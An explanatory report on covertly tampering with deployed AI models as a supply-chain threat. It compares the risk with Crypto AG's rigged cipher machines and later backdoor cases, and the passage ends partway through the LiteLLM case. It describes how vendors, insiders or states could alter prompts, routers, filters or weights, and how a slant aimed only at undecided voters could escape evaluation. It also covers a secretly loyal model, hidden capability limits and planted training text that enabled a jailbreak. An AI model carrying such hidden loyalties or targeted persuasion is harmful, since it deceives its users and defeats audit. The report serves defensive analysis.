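# Covert tampering with the behaviour of deployed AI models as a supply chain threat

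## What a deployed model consists of and who can change it

Covert tampering with an AI model means deliberately changing the model's behaviour and hiding the change from the people who rely on it. It is a kind of supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victim through a product, component or update the victim trusts. Such attacks are older than AI. For decades, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that two intelligence services secretly owned.

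The buyer of a chatbot usually never receives it, but sends text to a service and gets text back. The company that develops the model is the vendor. The operator is whoever controls the running service, which may be the vendor, a hosting company or a business that builds on the model. People already rely heavily on these services. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. It defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which includes freedom from changes that a vendor authorises to its own model but keeps secret.

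### The path of one question

Suppose that three weeks before a referendum on a new bridge, a voter asks a chatbot whether the bridge is worth its cost.

The operator places a system prompt before the voter's message. This prompt contains standing instructions, such as on tone, length or topics to avoid, which users normally do not see. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions from the platform (OpenAI itself) above those from developers who build on the model, and developers' instructions above the user's. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that whoever controls the platform level can change the other rules.

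A prompt is only text, so an edit can take effect within hours. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, and the company pushed a corrective prompt late on the Sunday it recognised the problem, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A single added line can make a model perform worse. On 16 April 2026, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the length of replies. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. An operator's version records are normally the only trace of such an edit, unless the operator publishes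 its prompts.

Next, the service may search for relevant passages and add them to the conversation. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) counts the document collections, the databases that index them and the services that turn text into a searchable form as parts of the supply chain. For the bridge question, these passages may supply most of the facts. The operator controls a curated collection, but an outside supplier may control the index, and anyone with a website controls the pages it adds to the open web. A new version of a document or page can affect answers as soon as the system fetches or indexes it. These changes are easier to trace than changes to prompts, at least where the answer cites its sources and the operator keeps dated copies.

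Many services also keep several models behind one name, and a router picks which one answers. The router in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as users switching models, so its choices could change without anyone deciding on a particular change. In September 2025 the company began testing a second kind of routing, which moved single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that the switch was obvious only to users who asked. The operator can log which model answered, but the user learns it only if the operator provides a label.

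The chosen model computes its answer using its weights, which are numbers set by training. Changing them in a controlled way requires more training, which takes data, computing power and people with access to the training systems. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same product name. The April update that made the model flattering reached users over two days, and the full rollback took around 24 hours. Replacing one finished file of weights with another is faster than training one, and Banerjee and Aarne single out such swaps as a concern. They propose that developers sign and verify a checksum at each stage, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. Changes to weights leave the fullest record inside the vendor, including saved versions, training data and test results. Less may be made public, and OpenAI conceded that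 its release notes for the April update had too little information.

Filters may block a response before the user sees any of it. Anthropic describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says they run on every request to Fable 5 and check web results, files and stored memory as well as the user's message. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. Different filters alone can turn one model into two products. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

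An operator can replace a filter without changing the model's weights. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own platforms on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow, so for a time the same question could get different treatment depending on where the customer bought access. Anthropic has chosen to disclose when one of Fable's filters acts. Users of the app see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and developers get a coded reason for the refusal. Anthropic has also chosen to keep 30 days of traffic.

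So the operator has most of the evidence of a change, and a customer who suspects one has much less. Even the operator can find that evidence hard to interpret. The Claude Code prompt change was one of three in March and April 2026 that affected different users on different schedules. Anthropic's engineers at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and they needed over a week to find the cause of one bug even with access to the code. InfoQ (2025) reported that the effects of three infrastructure faults, which had degraded Claude's answers the previous summer, were also hard to distinguish from normal variation at first.

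### What counts as covert tampering

A change anywhere along this path is covert tampering if someone makes it deliberately, the people who rely on the model are not told, and it advances the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. The term "principal" comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which discusses models with an undisclosed disposition to favour such an actor. The definition here also covers changes to prompts, routers and filters.

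The tampering that matters most for public opinion changes a model's persuasion target, meaning the people someone has set it to influence and the opinion or choice it is to favour. For example, an assistant whose persuasion target is undecided voters and a yes vote could give most people a balanced account of a bridge referendum but favour yes when undecided voters ask. Every sentence in its answers might be true. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of subversion, because evaluators can uncover it by prompting the model repeatedly on political topics. That seems right when the bias appears for every user, but it is much less reassuring when only undecided voters see it, since an evaluator would have to ask as one of them.

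A published content policy does not meet all three conditions. It is deliberate and usually serves the company, but it is not covert. In the Model Spec, under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Because this rule is published, outsiders can hold the company to it.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is a harder case. The company had made the model give weaker help with building frontier AI systems, and the 319-page system card, quoted by Willison (2026), stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a user could therefore get a deliberately worse answer without knowing it. The safeguards served Anthropic's stated aim of not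 speeding up rivals who might lack safeguards. They were disclosed to anyone who read the system card, but users could not detect them from the model's answers.

On balance, the safeguard falls just outside the definition, because anyone could learn from the system card that the rule existed and roughly whom it affected. Without that passage, it would have met all three conditions. Critics noticed the rule within hours, and the next day Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. The company's defence, which Willison also reproduced, was that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower. That is a fair reason to keep quiet about how a filter works but a poor reason to hide that it has acted, and Anthropic itself called the choice the wrong tradeoff.

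Censorship under a public law also fails the second condition. If a statute forbids chatbots to question a country's borders, the restriction is deliberate and serves a state, but people can read the statute and discount the answers. The censorship would meet the condition if a ministry sent the vendor a confidential list that went beyond the statute, or if the vendor quietly applied the rule to users abroad.

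Whether advertising in a deployed model is covert tampering depends on disclosure. ChatGPT's advertisements serve the advertisers who pay for them, but OpenAI labels them as sponsored, separates them from the answer and keeps them away from political topics, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can check the label, but they cannot check the company's promise that advertisements do not influence the answers. If a payment changed the answer itself without notice, that would be covert tampering.

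Accidental bias does not count as tampering because nobody intended it. OpenAI's early assessment was that GPT-4o became flattering because several changes that had each looked beneficial combined badly. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI meant to ship the update but not the flattery. The model's answers would look the same if someone had caused the flattery deliberately, so telling an accident from tampering requires records of who changed what and why.

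The last case shows that the definition is too broad. An outsider who plants hidden instructions on a web page, hoping that a chatbot will read them, meets all three conditions by acting deliberately, telling nobody and serving somebody's interests, but changes only what the model reads. The definition therefore has to cover changes to the service's own parts and exclude hostile input. However, the outsider's text becomes part of the service if the operator copies the page into its curated collection or the vendor trains on it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese vendor, used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules.

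### Vendor, insider, state

The vendor has the widest access. It can change the weights, and every other part if it also runs the service, without breaking any internal rule. It may do so for commercial reasons, because of an owner's politics, or under pressure from a government.

An insider is an employee or contractor who uses legitimate access for purposes the company has not approved, because of ideology, a grievance or recruitment by someone else. Insiders can usually reach only some parts of a deployed model, but they know where the monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne want particular scrutiny of executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. An executive who acts with the company's authority is better counted as the vendor than as an insider. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main US computer-crime statute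 covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold. Insiders can also cause harm unknowingly. The US government definition that Apollo Research quotes covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an engineer tricked into approving a change.

A state normally has to gain access by recruiting an insider, breaking in, or compelling or owning the vendor. It has the most money and patience of the three, and its motives range from espionage to influencing another country's politics. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems and insiders moderately likely. They mostly discount criminals seeking money, who can make more from theft and ransomware.

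### Attestation and audit, hosted and downloadable

Attestation is signed evidence that a particular piece of software, model or prompt is the one running, while an audit examines how a model behaves or how it came to be. Suppose an auditor finds in May that the assistant is even-handed about the bridge. If attestation in June confirms that the weights, prompt, router and filters are the same, the May finding still applies, within the limits of that audit. Without attestation, the operator could have changed any of them since the audit. Attestation alone is not enough either, because a model that somebody tampered with in training will still match its signature.

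Where the model runs also affects how much a customer can check. The operator of a hosted model holds every part and can change any of them between one question and the next. Customers who download the weights hold the file themselves, and can fingerprint it, freeze it and test it in private for as long as they like. But the weights usually come with other files. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an adapter, a small add-on file, can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same, and that a download may include code that runs when the model loads. The survey recommends signed files, fingerprints and loading in an isolated environment. None of this helps if the tampering happened before release. Every customer then downloads the same altered model, and no later update from the vendor will repair the copies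 already in use. Many businesses pay a hosting company to run an open model for them, so they have to trust the vendor for the weights and the host for everything else.

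## Crypto AG, a supplier secretly owned by two intelligence services

Like a customer who downloads a model's weights, Crypto AG's customers had the product in their possession. They kept their cipher machines in their own embassies and barracks, where they could open, test and guard them. This did not protect their messages, because the agencies that supplied the machines' inner workings were also intercepting the messages.

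Most of what is public comes from two internal histories. The CIA completed one in 2004, and officials of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, compiled the other in 2008. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of The Washington Post's investigation, draws on both. The people who ran the operation thought it a triumph, so their histories may be biased in its favour. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, provided some independent checking by comparing the CIA history with Swiss files. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), it had no doubt that the document was authentic, but found some details about Switzerland wrong.

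### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swede, made his fortune in the Second World War, when an American factory built about 140,000 of his portable cipher machines for the US Army. He then moved his business to Switzerland, which had lower taxes and fewer export restrictions. In the early 1950s he developed the CX-52, which defeated the methods American codebreakers had used on his earlier machines. William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker and a close friend of Hagelin's, proposed that he sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, sell weaker ones to everyone else, and receive compensation for the lost sales.

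Accounts differ on when Friedman and Hagelin agreed on this. The Daily Herald describes a handshake over dinner in Washington in 1951. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, American officials rejected Friedman's drafts in 1950 and 1951, and Hagelin went home and behaved as if he had a deal anyway. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon* gives the date as 1953. The National Security Archive (2020) points to a proposal that Friedman took to Switzerland in February 1955. Nobody put the understanding in writing and the two sides revised it several times, so these dates may mark stages of the same arrangement.

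According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin also broke the understanding in 1957, when unsold CX-52s were piling up, by secretly selling 347 of them to countries that were not supposed to get them. In 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing as a licensing agreement. The Daily Herald reports that the CIA paid Hagelin $855,000 and a retainer of $70,000 a year, while Crypto Museum gives $600,000 and $75,000.

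Until then, the Americans had mostly controlled who could buy good machines. Electronics let them weaken the machines themselves. Crypto AG had little experience with circuits, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service, designed the cipher for the company's first electronic model, the H-460. Crypto AG could now sell a machine that looked better than the old mechanical ones but encrypted messages in a way that was easier for the NSA to break.

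By the end of the 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and French and German intelligence both wanted to buy his company. The CIA agreed to buy it with the Germans on condition that the French were excluded, and in June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought it in equal shares. The Daily Herald gives the price as approximately $5.75 million, while Crypto Museum gives it as 25 million Swiss francs, which it converts to about $7 million. The two sources probably describe the same payment, since at the 1970 rate of a little over four francs to the dollar, 25 million francs was just under $6 million. The partners called their operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon. Their code name for the company was Minerva, which is also the title of the CIA history.

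Crypto AG's sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. At times, including in the 1980s, its machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The number of customer countries is less certain. The Daily Herald reports more than 120, as does DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), but DW was summarising the same investigation. Dobson and colleagues give a figure of over sixty, possibly because they cover a shorter period, whereas the higher count extends well into this century.

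The Germans left after a crisis in 1992 and 1993 that made them fear exposure. The Daily Herald reports that on 9 September 1993 they agreed to sell their half to the CIA for $17 million. The GPDel dates their withdrawal to the end of 1993, Dobson and colleagues date it to 1994, and Crypto Museum lists the CIA as sole owner from 30 June 1994. An agreement in 1993 and a transfer in 1994 would fit all of these. The CIA then kept the shrinking company running with subsidies until 2018, when its managers bought the Swiss part of the business and Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the international part. DW reports that the CIA dissolved the company that year, but the formal liquidation came on 31 October 2019, according to Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG*.

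### Who knew, and who designed the ciphers

After the purchase, Sture Nyberg, who ran the company, was the only member of the new board who knew of the CIA's involvement. The chief executives who followed him also knew. The rest of the workforce, which grew to more than 250 people, did not know, and neither did Hagelin's son, who sold the machines in the Americas.

On paper, the owner was an entity created by Marxer and Goop, a Liechtenstein law firm. The company had bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and are not registered to a name. The law firm acted for a German trust company, which in turn acted for a federal property office working for the BND. According to Crypto Museum, the lawyers believed the trust company was the owner, the trust company believed the property office was, and neither knew that the CIA held half the shares. The lawyers may have known more than this,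 however. The BND history, as quoted by the Daily Herald, attributes their annual fee mainly to "their silence and acceptance".

The partners also had a cover story. If anyone pressed the question of ownership, Siemens, the German technology company that advised Crypto AG on business and technical matters, would pretend to be the owner. The head of Motorola, whose engineers developed some of the machines, heard this story too. He knew that American intelligence supplied the designs but believed that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

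The German cipher service passed its cipher designs to the factory through Siemens's advisory board. The NSA worked through a front company, Intercom Associates, whose "consultants" advised Crypto AG directly or gave the designs to Motorola. Cipher machines like Crypto AG's mix a message with a long stream of characters that has to be unpredictable. In the rigged machines, the stream looked random but followed a pattern that the NSA could find with its computers. The agencies still had to intercept the messages, but they could sometimes decode in seconds what might otherwise have taken months.

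Crypto AG made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. In the mechanical era, the manual could be the only difference between versions. Papers from 1957 described by the National Security Archive sort customers into three tiers of security, with secret marks on the instructions to tell them apart. Later the company could give each customer a separate algorithm. The owners quarrelled about which countries belonged on the secure list. The BND did not want to sell rigged machines to allies, but the Americans would sell them to almost anyone. Over time Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey all lost their place on the list.

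### Engineers and customers who noticed

Crypto AG's engineers kept finding the flaws. Peter Frutiger, who headed research and development, repaired Syria's machines without asking headquarters, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, fired Frutiger in 1977. The firing infuriated the CIA, which would rather have kept him on the payroll to keep him quiet. Frutiger gave a different account to a Swiss newspaper in 2020, as reported by Crypto Museum. He said he had known about the operation, had cooperated with it, and had left for reasons of conscience.

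The next year Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom the NSA thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, concluded that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch then designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read messages encrypted with it. The factory built fifty machines with this algorithm before managers noticed. They went back to the weak algorithm for the rest and sold the fifty strong machines to banks.

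Managers usually told the staff that the outside designs came from consultants at Siemens. When that explanation stopped convincing people, Wagner admitted to some of the researchers that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took him to mean that the German government imposed limits, and the complaints died down. The agencies found a better solution in 1979, when Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, became the company's scientific adviser. He secretly met the American and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought back designs that no one at the company had the standing to challenge. By then the agencies had agreed that a weakness must be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, must look like a mistake.

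Some customers also noticed. By 1976 the Italians and Egyptians had found that the H-460's cipher was weak, and in June 1979 the Argentine navy found a hole in the company's flagship HC-500 series, of which it had sold more than 1,700 machines. Crypto AG offered a repair each time. The NSA designed the HC-500 fix, which closed the hole but left the machines' messages readable with more computing power. According to Dobson and colleagues, suspicious customers usually got an upgrade that was no more secure. When Chile threatened to change supplier, Widman promised the country its own algorithm.

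After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina was sure that its Crypto AG equipment had exposed its communications to Britain. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, insisting that the main machines were unbreakable, and the Argentines kept buying from the company.

### Buehler, the press and the Swiss inquiry

Iran had worried about its machines since 1986, when President Reagan said publicly that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had reported a bombing to Tripoli. This revealed that someone was reading Libyan messages, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG equipment. In 1992 Iranian authorities arrested Hans Buehler, one of the company's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the company's secret owners or the weaknesses in its machines. Crypto AG paid $1 million for his release. The BND secretly provided the money because the CIA refused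 to contribute to a ransom.

Buehler came home in January 1993 convinced that his interrogators knew more about his employer than he did. The company dismissed him that spring, and he took his suspicions to the press. In 1994 Swiss television broadcast his account and that of Frutiger, whose identity it concealed. Michael Grupe, then the company's chief executive, went on air to deny claims he knew were true. In December 1995 The Baltimore Sun reported that NSA officials posing as consultants had met Crypto AG's executives in the 1970s, and that a company employee had written down the officials' real names. Crypto AG called such stories "pure invention". At least six countries, including Italy, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

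Between March and November 1994, the Swiss federal police questioned Buehler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers of Crypto AG, of whom only two could describe any tampering. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but acknowledged in their final report of May 1995 that they had not identified the true owners. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. But the service wanted to read those machines' traffic itself, so it told the police that it had no evidence of foreign services behind Crypto AG, and it withheld what it knew from the defence minister.

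On 11 February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland published their findings from the two internal histories. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, remarked that this "isn't really news", because specialists had long known that the machines were rigged. They had lacked proof and detail, above all about who owned the firm. The affair also hurt Crypto AG's successor, Linde's company Crypto International. Switzerland had withdrawn its export licence, and it later laid off 83 of its 85 employees.

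The GPDel opened its inquiry two days after the broadcasts and heard 32 current and former federal officials. According to the Swiss Parliament's *Fall Crypto AG*, the delegation's report was published on 10 November 2020 and the government replied in May 2021. The delegation concluded that the Swiss service had in effect cooperated with the Americans, who had agreed to let it learn about the weak ciphers. The cooperation was lawful, but it made the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did. The delegation also thought it wrong that no defence minister had heard of the operation until 2019.

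### Why the safeguards failed

Crypto AG's reputation was partly circular. Linde had heard the allegations before he bought the international business in 2018 but thought they were "just rumors". The customer list reassured him because he assumed the governments on it had tested the products thoroughly and would have left if anything were wrong. Each of those governments could have made the same assumption about the others.

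Swiss neutrality also gave customers less assurance than it seemed to, because it was the foreign policy of the country where the factory stood and had no bearing on who owned the company. The GPDel points out that trust in Swiss neutrality is what makes a Swiss firm attractive as cover for a foreign service. Swiss foreign intelligence, the one neutral body that did learn the truth, gained more from keeping quiet.

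Customer testing worked better than the outcome suggests, since Italy, Egypt and Argentina all found real weaknesses. But finding a weakness does not prove that someone put it there deliberately, and the partners chose weaknesses that would look like errors. In 1977 a former head of research and development, the post Frutiger had held, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and made it build in flaws. The army's signals office suggested obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It had found only that the circuits did not match the user documentation.

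A customer with good evidence of a flaw still had to get it fixed, and usually asked Crypto AG to do it. This may have been the most damaging failure, because the owners learned from the complaint which weakness the customer had found and could install another during the repair.

Contracts could not make up for this. Threatening to cancel works on a supplier that needs the money, but Crypto AG's owners wanted its customers' messages, and by the mid-1990s they were paying to keep it in business. A customer who alleged deliberate sabotage would have needed proof of intent, which was in the files of the CIA and the BND. Switching suppliers was also slow, and many governments never got round to replacing their machines. Another supplier was not necessarily safer. According to the Daily Herald, the CIA secretly acquired a second firm in the sector and propped up a third.

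Crypto AG sold Switzerland secure machines, which the GPDel attributes partly to the Swiss authorities' ability to check the equipment and influence its design. The GPDel recommends suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. Being based in Switzerland is clearly not enough, since another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure devices to the federal administration. The expertise to inspect a product and access to its designers seem to have mattered more.

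### How far the analogy with AI goes

The part of the case that carries over best to AI is the institution. For 48 years, very few people at Crypto AG knew about the tampering, even though the company employed many capable engineers. This weakens the objection that an AI vendor could not tamper with its own model because too many employees would have to know. Some of the staff who noticed the tampering talked about it, but the matter was settled only when the owners' own records leaked. However, honest engineers repeatedly broke the operation by improving the product, and this could also happen at an AI company, where many researchers test and retrain each model.

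As with Crypto AG's repairs, a fix to an AI model is weak evidence of good faith unless someone independent can examine what changed. Honest and dishonest vendors alike would release a new version after users complained that a chatbot was biased.

A rigged chatbot does a different kind of harm from a rigged cipher machine, though. Crypto AG's rigged machines delivered every message intact, and the damage happened at a listening station, where the customer couldn't see it. A chatbot that favours one side of the bridge referendum has to persuade voters in sentences they can read and save, so users have the evidence. That evidence is harder to interpret, however. Spoerndli and Caflisch could judge a cipher weak from 100 characters, whereas one slanted answer about a bridge might be a reasonable opinion.

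Users of a public model can also compare what they get, which Crypto AG's customers could not. Governments do not show each other their cipher equipment, and when the Argentine navy found a flaw in its own in 1979, it wanted the company to keep the flaw from neighbouring countries so that the navy could exploit it against them. This secrecy let two versions of a product coexist for decades. Anyone can put the same question to a chatbot from two accounts and publish both answers, so a slant that reaches everybody is much riskier for the principal than a weak cipher was. Comparing answers helps less if the slant reaches only a narrow group, such as undecided voters.

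Customers of a hosted AI model are worse off than Crypto AG's customers in one respect, because the operator can change the model without their cooperation and they have no old version to keep for comparison. Crypto AG could change a machine after the sale only with the customer's cooperation and at some expense. The 1979 fix for one type of machine required a skilled engineer to solder three new chips onto a circuit board, and the customer could have kept an old board. A Swiss laboratory needed years to get hold of one suspect machine, but the machine still existed by then. An investigator who wants to examine last month's chatbot needs the operator to have kept a copy, and needs some proof that the copy is the version that was running.

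The case cannot show how common such arrangements are, because it is known from leaked documents, and an operation whose documents never leaked would be missing from the record. It was probably not unique, however. A 2007 Swiss defence ministry fact sheet cited by the GPDel stated that many makers of cipher equipment built in weaknesses for certain customers, and attributed the practice to American intelligence and some of its allies.

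A government that buys a private deployment of a model for its officials is probably the AI customer most like Crypto AG's customers. Outsiders cannot query that version, the officials' conversations are confidential, and the vendor maintains it. The government loses most of the protection that comes from millions of people using the same public service, so it would need to be able to inspect the product itself, much as the Swiss authorities could.

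## Other hardware and software compromises, and how each was found

Crypto AG's customers could find flaws but could not prove who had put them there until the histories leaked. Other supply-chain compromises ended differently, and the table compares the best-documented ones. LiteLLM, a software package that many AI services use to reach their models, has two rows because attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

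| Case | Actor | Point of entry | Time before discovery | Exposed | Who noticed what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper firewalls and the Dual EC standard | Unknown; probably a state | Unauthorised change to the firewalls' operating system | About 3 years (2012 to December 2015) | No full count; about 26,000 devices visible on the internet | Juniper found code in an internal review that it had not approved |
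| SolarWinds Orion | Russian foreign intelligence, according to the US government | The system that built the updates | About 9 months (March to December 2020) | Up to 18,000 organisations | FireEye, a security firm, questioned an unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
| XZ Utils | "Jia Tan", real identity unknown | A maintainer's position, earned over about two years | 5 weeks (February to March 2024) | Mainly users of very new Linux versions | Andres Freund, a software engineer, saw slow logins and odd errors |
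| ANOM phones | FBI, with Australian police | The supplier itself | Ran for over 2½ years (2018 to 2021), until the FBI announced it | About 12,000 devices | A blogger found suspicious network connections, but few users acted on it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A group known as TeamPCP | A stolen publishing credential | 79 minutes at most | 47,000 to 119,000 downloads | An engineer's computer crashed |
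| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unknown | A leaked key that led to the release system | 27 minutes after publication, 11 days after the break-in | Unknown | An outside security researcher reported the new release |

### Juniper and the Dual EC standard

Encryption depends on numbers that attackers cannot predict. Dual EC was a method of generating such numbers. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted it in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor*. The method uses fixed constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that let them predict the output. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but they could not show that anyone had such a number. NIST dropped the method only in 2014, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden linked the weakness to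 the NSA.

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper said it had chosen its own constant and ran the output through a second generator, which should have made the weakness harmless. In December 2015 it announced that its software contained unauthorised code. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, traced the more sophisticated of two flaws to a change in one Dual EC constant. The change let an eavesdropper decrypt the traffic. They also found that a programming error had caused the software to skip the second generator.

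An earlier version of their work, *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, refers only to "unknown attackers". Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a Chinese group. If they were right, one state probably took over a weakness that another had helped to create.

The other flaw was a hidden master password. eWeek's *Encryption Backdoor Debate Heats Up With Juniper Breach Discovery* dates the password to September 2012 and the decryption flaw to a later release. The order was probably the reverse, since researchers soon found the password in fewer versions than Juniper had first believed, according to the trade magazine CIO. isotope13, an unsigned online catalogue of such incidents, also dates the decryption flaw, an altered constant, to 2012 and puts the announcement 1,202 days later.

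Juniper credited an internal code review with the discovery but published no details of the rogue code, so outsiders had to work out what it did by comparing old and patched versions. The first patch undid the intruder's change by restoring Juniper's earlier constant, but it left the questionable Dual EC design in place. Juniper did not promise to replace Dual EC until January 2016.

The altered firewalls worked normally, so customers had no reason to complain. A reviewer who reads source code can at least ask why a constant has changed, but nobody can review a model's weights this way. There are billions of them, training changes nearly all of them, and no single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could check.

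### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the system that built Orion and added a hidden way in to updates released between March and June 2020. As many as 18,000 organisations may have received these updates, according to Dark Reading's *18,000 Organizations Possibly Compromised in Massive Supply-Chain Cyberattack*. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had made further use of the access at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had issued an emergency directive on the compromise, *ED 21-01* (2020), on 13 December 2020. A note on the directive records that the US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, in April 2021.

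FireEye was among the victims, along with the Treasury and the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, according to Faegre Drinker's *Cyberattack on SolarWinds Product Victimizes Public and Private Sector Targets* (2020). Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, later told CBS that the discovery began when an employee's account showed a second registered phone. Security staff called the employee, who had not registered it. FireEye traced the intrusion back to Orion and warned others.

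The US Justice Department had come close to finding the compromise months earlier. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the department saw unusual traffic in May 2020 from a server running a trial copy of Orion. It called in outside investigators, who suspected the software and asked SolarWinds about it. SolarWinds' engineers found nothing wrong, and the department later bought the product. As with Crypto AG's repairs, the customer had a real clue but relied on the supplier to interpret it.

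XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in nearly every Linux system. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version containing a backdoor that would have given its maker control over many servers.

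Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was measuring performance when he noticed that remote logins used too much processing power. He had also seen unexplained errors from a memory-checking tool. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), his message to a public security mailing list, Freund wrote that he first suspected only the copy of xz distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, but then found the backdoor in the original project. According to a summary on Linux Compatible, the exposed systems were mostly very new or continuously updated versions of Linux. If no one had noticed the backdoor for a few more months, it could have reached the less frequently updated versions that most companies run.

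Freund also considered whether somebody had broken into the maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because the maintainer had written to several mailing lists about "fixes" for the errors (quoted in Delalande, 2024). Other developers had noticed these errors, and the attacker used the fixes to hide their cause.

### ANOM, a phone company run by the police

ANOM sold encrypted phones to organised criminals. In 2018, after the FBI shut down a rival supplier, a developer building ANOM offered it to the bureau in the hope of a lighter sentence. From then on, every message also went to the police. The FBI let criminals recommend the phones to one another, beginning in Australia. The US Justice Department announced the operation on 8 June 2021, counting more than 12,000 devices in over 100 countries and 27 million messages. By then, police had arrested more than 800 people.

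The FBI controlled ANOM, as the CIA and the BND had controlled Crypto AG, so it did not need to break into the supplier. After police took down Sky, another encrypted phone service, in March 2021, the number of active ANOM users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000, so many of those who changed supplier for safety moved to one run by the FBI.

The same month, an anonymous blogger who had examined an ANOM phone's network connections called the product a scam. Many of the addresses belonged to companies in the United States, Australia and allied countries, which worried the blogger. The suspicion was right, but the evidence was ambiguous because ordinary phones also contact American companies all day. The FBI chose when to end the operation, and did so close to the expiry of a court order in the country that had been collecting the messages for it.

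### LiteLLM and other AI packages

Most AI services contain a lot of ordinary software. LiteLLM, for example, lets programmers call more than 100 models through one interface and can route each request to one of them, so it handles both the question and the answer. Programmers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of code. It had 15 to 20 million downloads a week in early 2026, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

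On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole passwords and access keys. Datadog Security Labs attributes the attack to TeamPCP, which had already compromised other software, including Trivy, a tool that checks code for security problems. LiteLLM used Trivy in its release process, which is how a publishing credential leaked.

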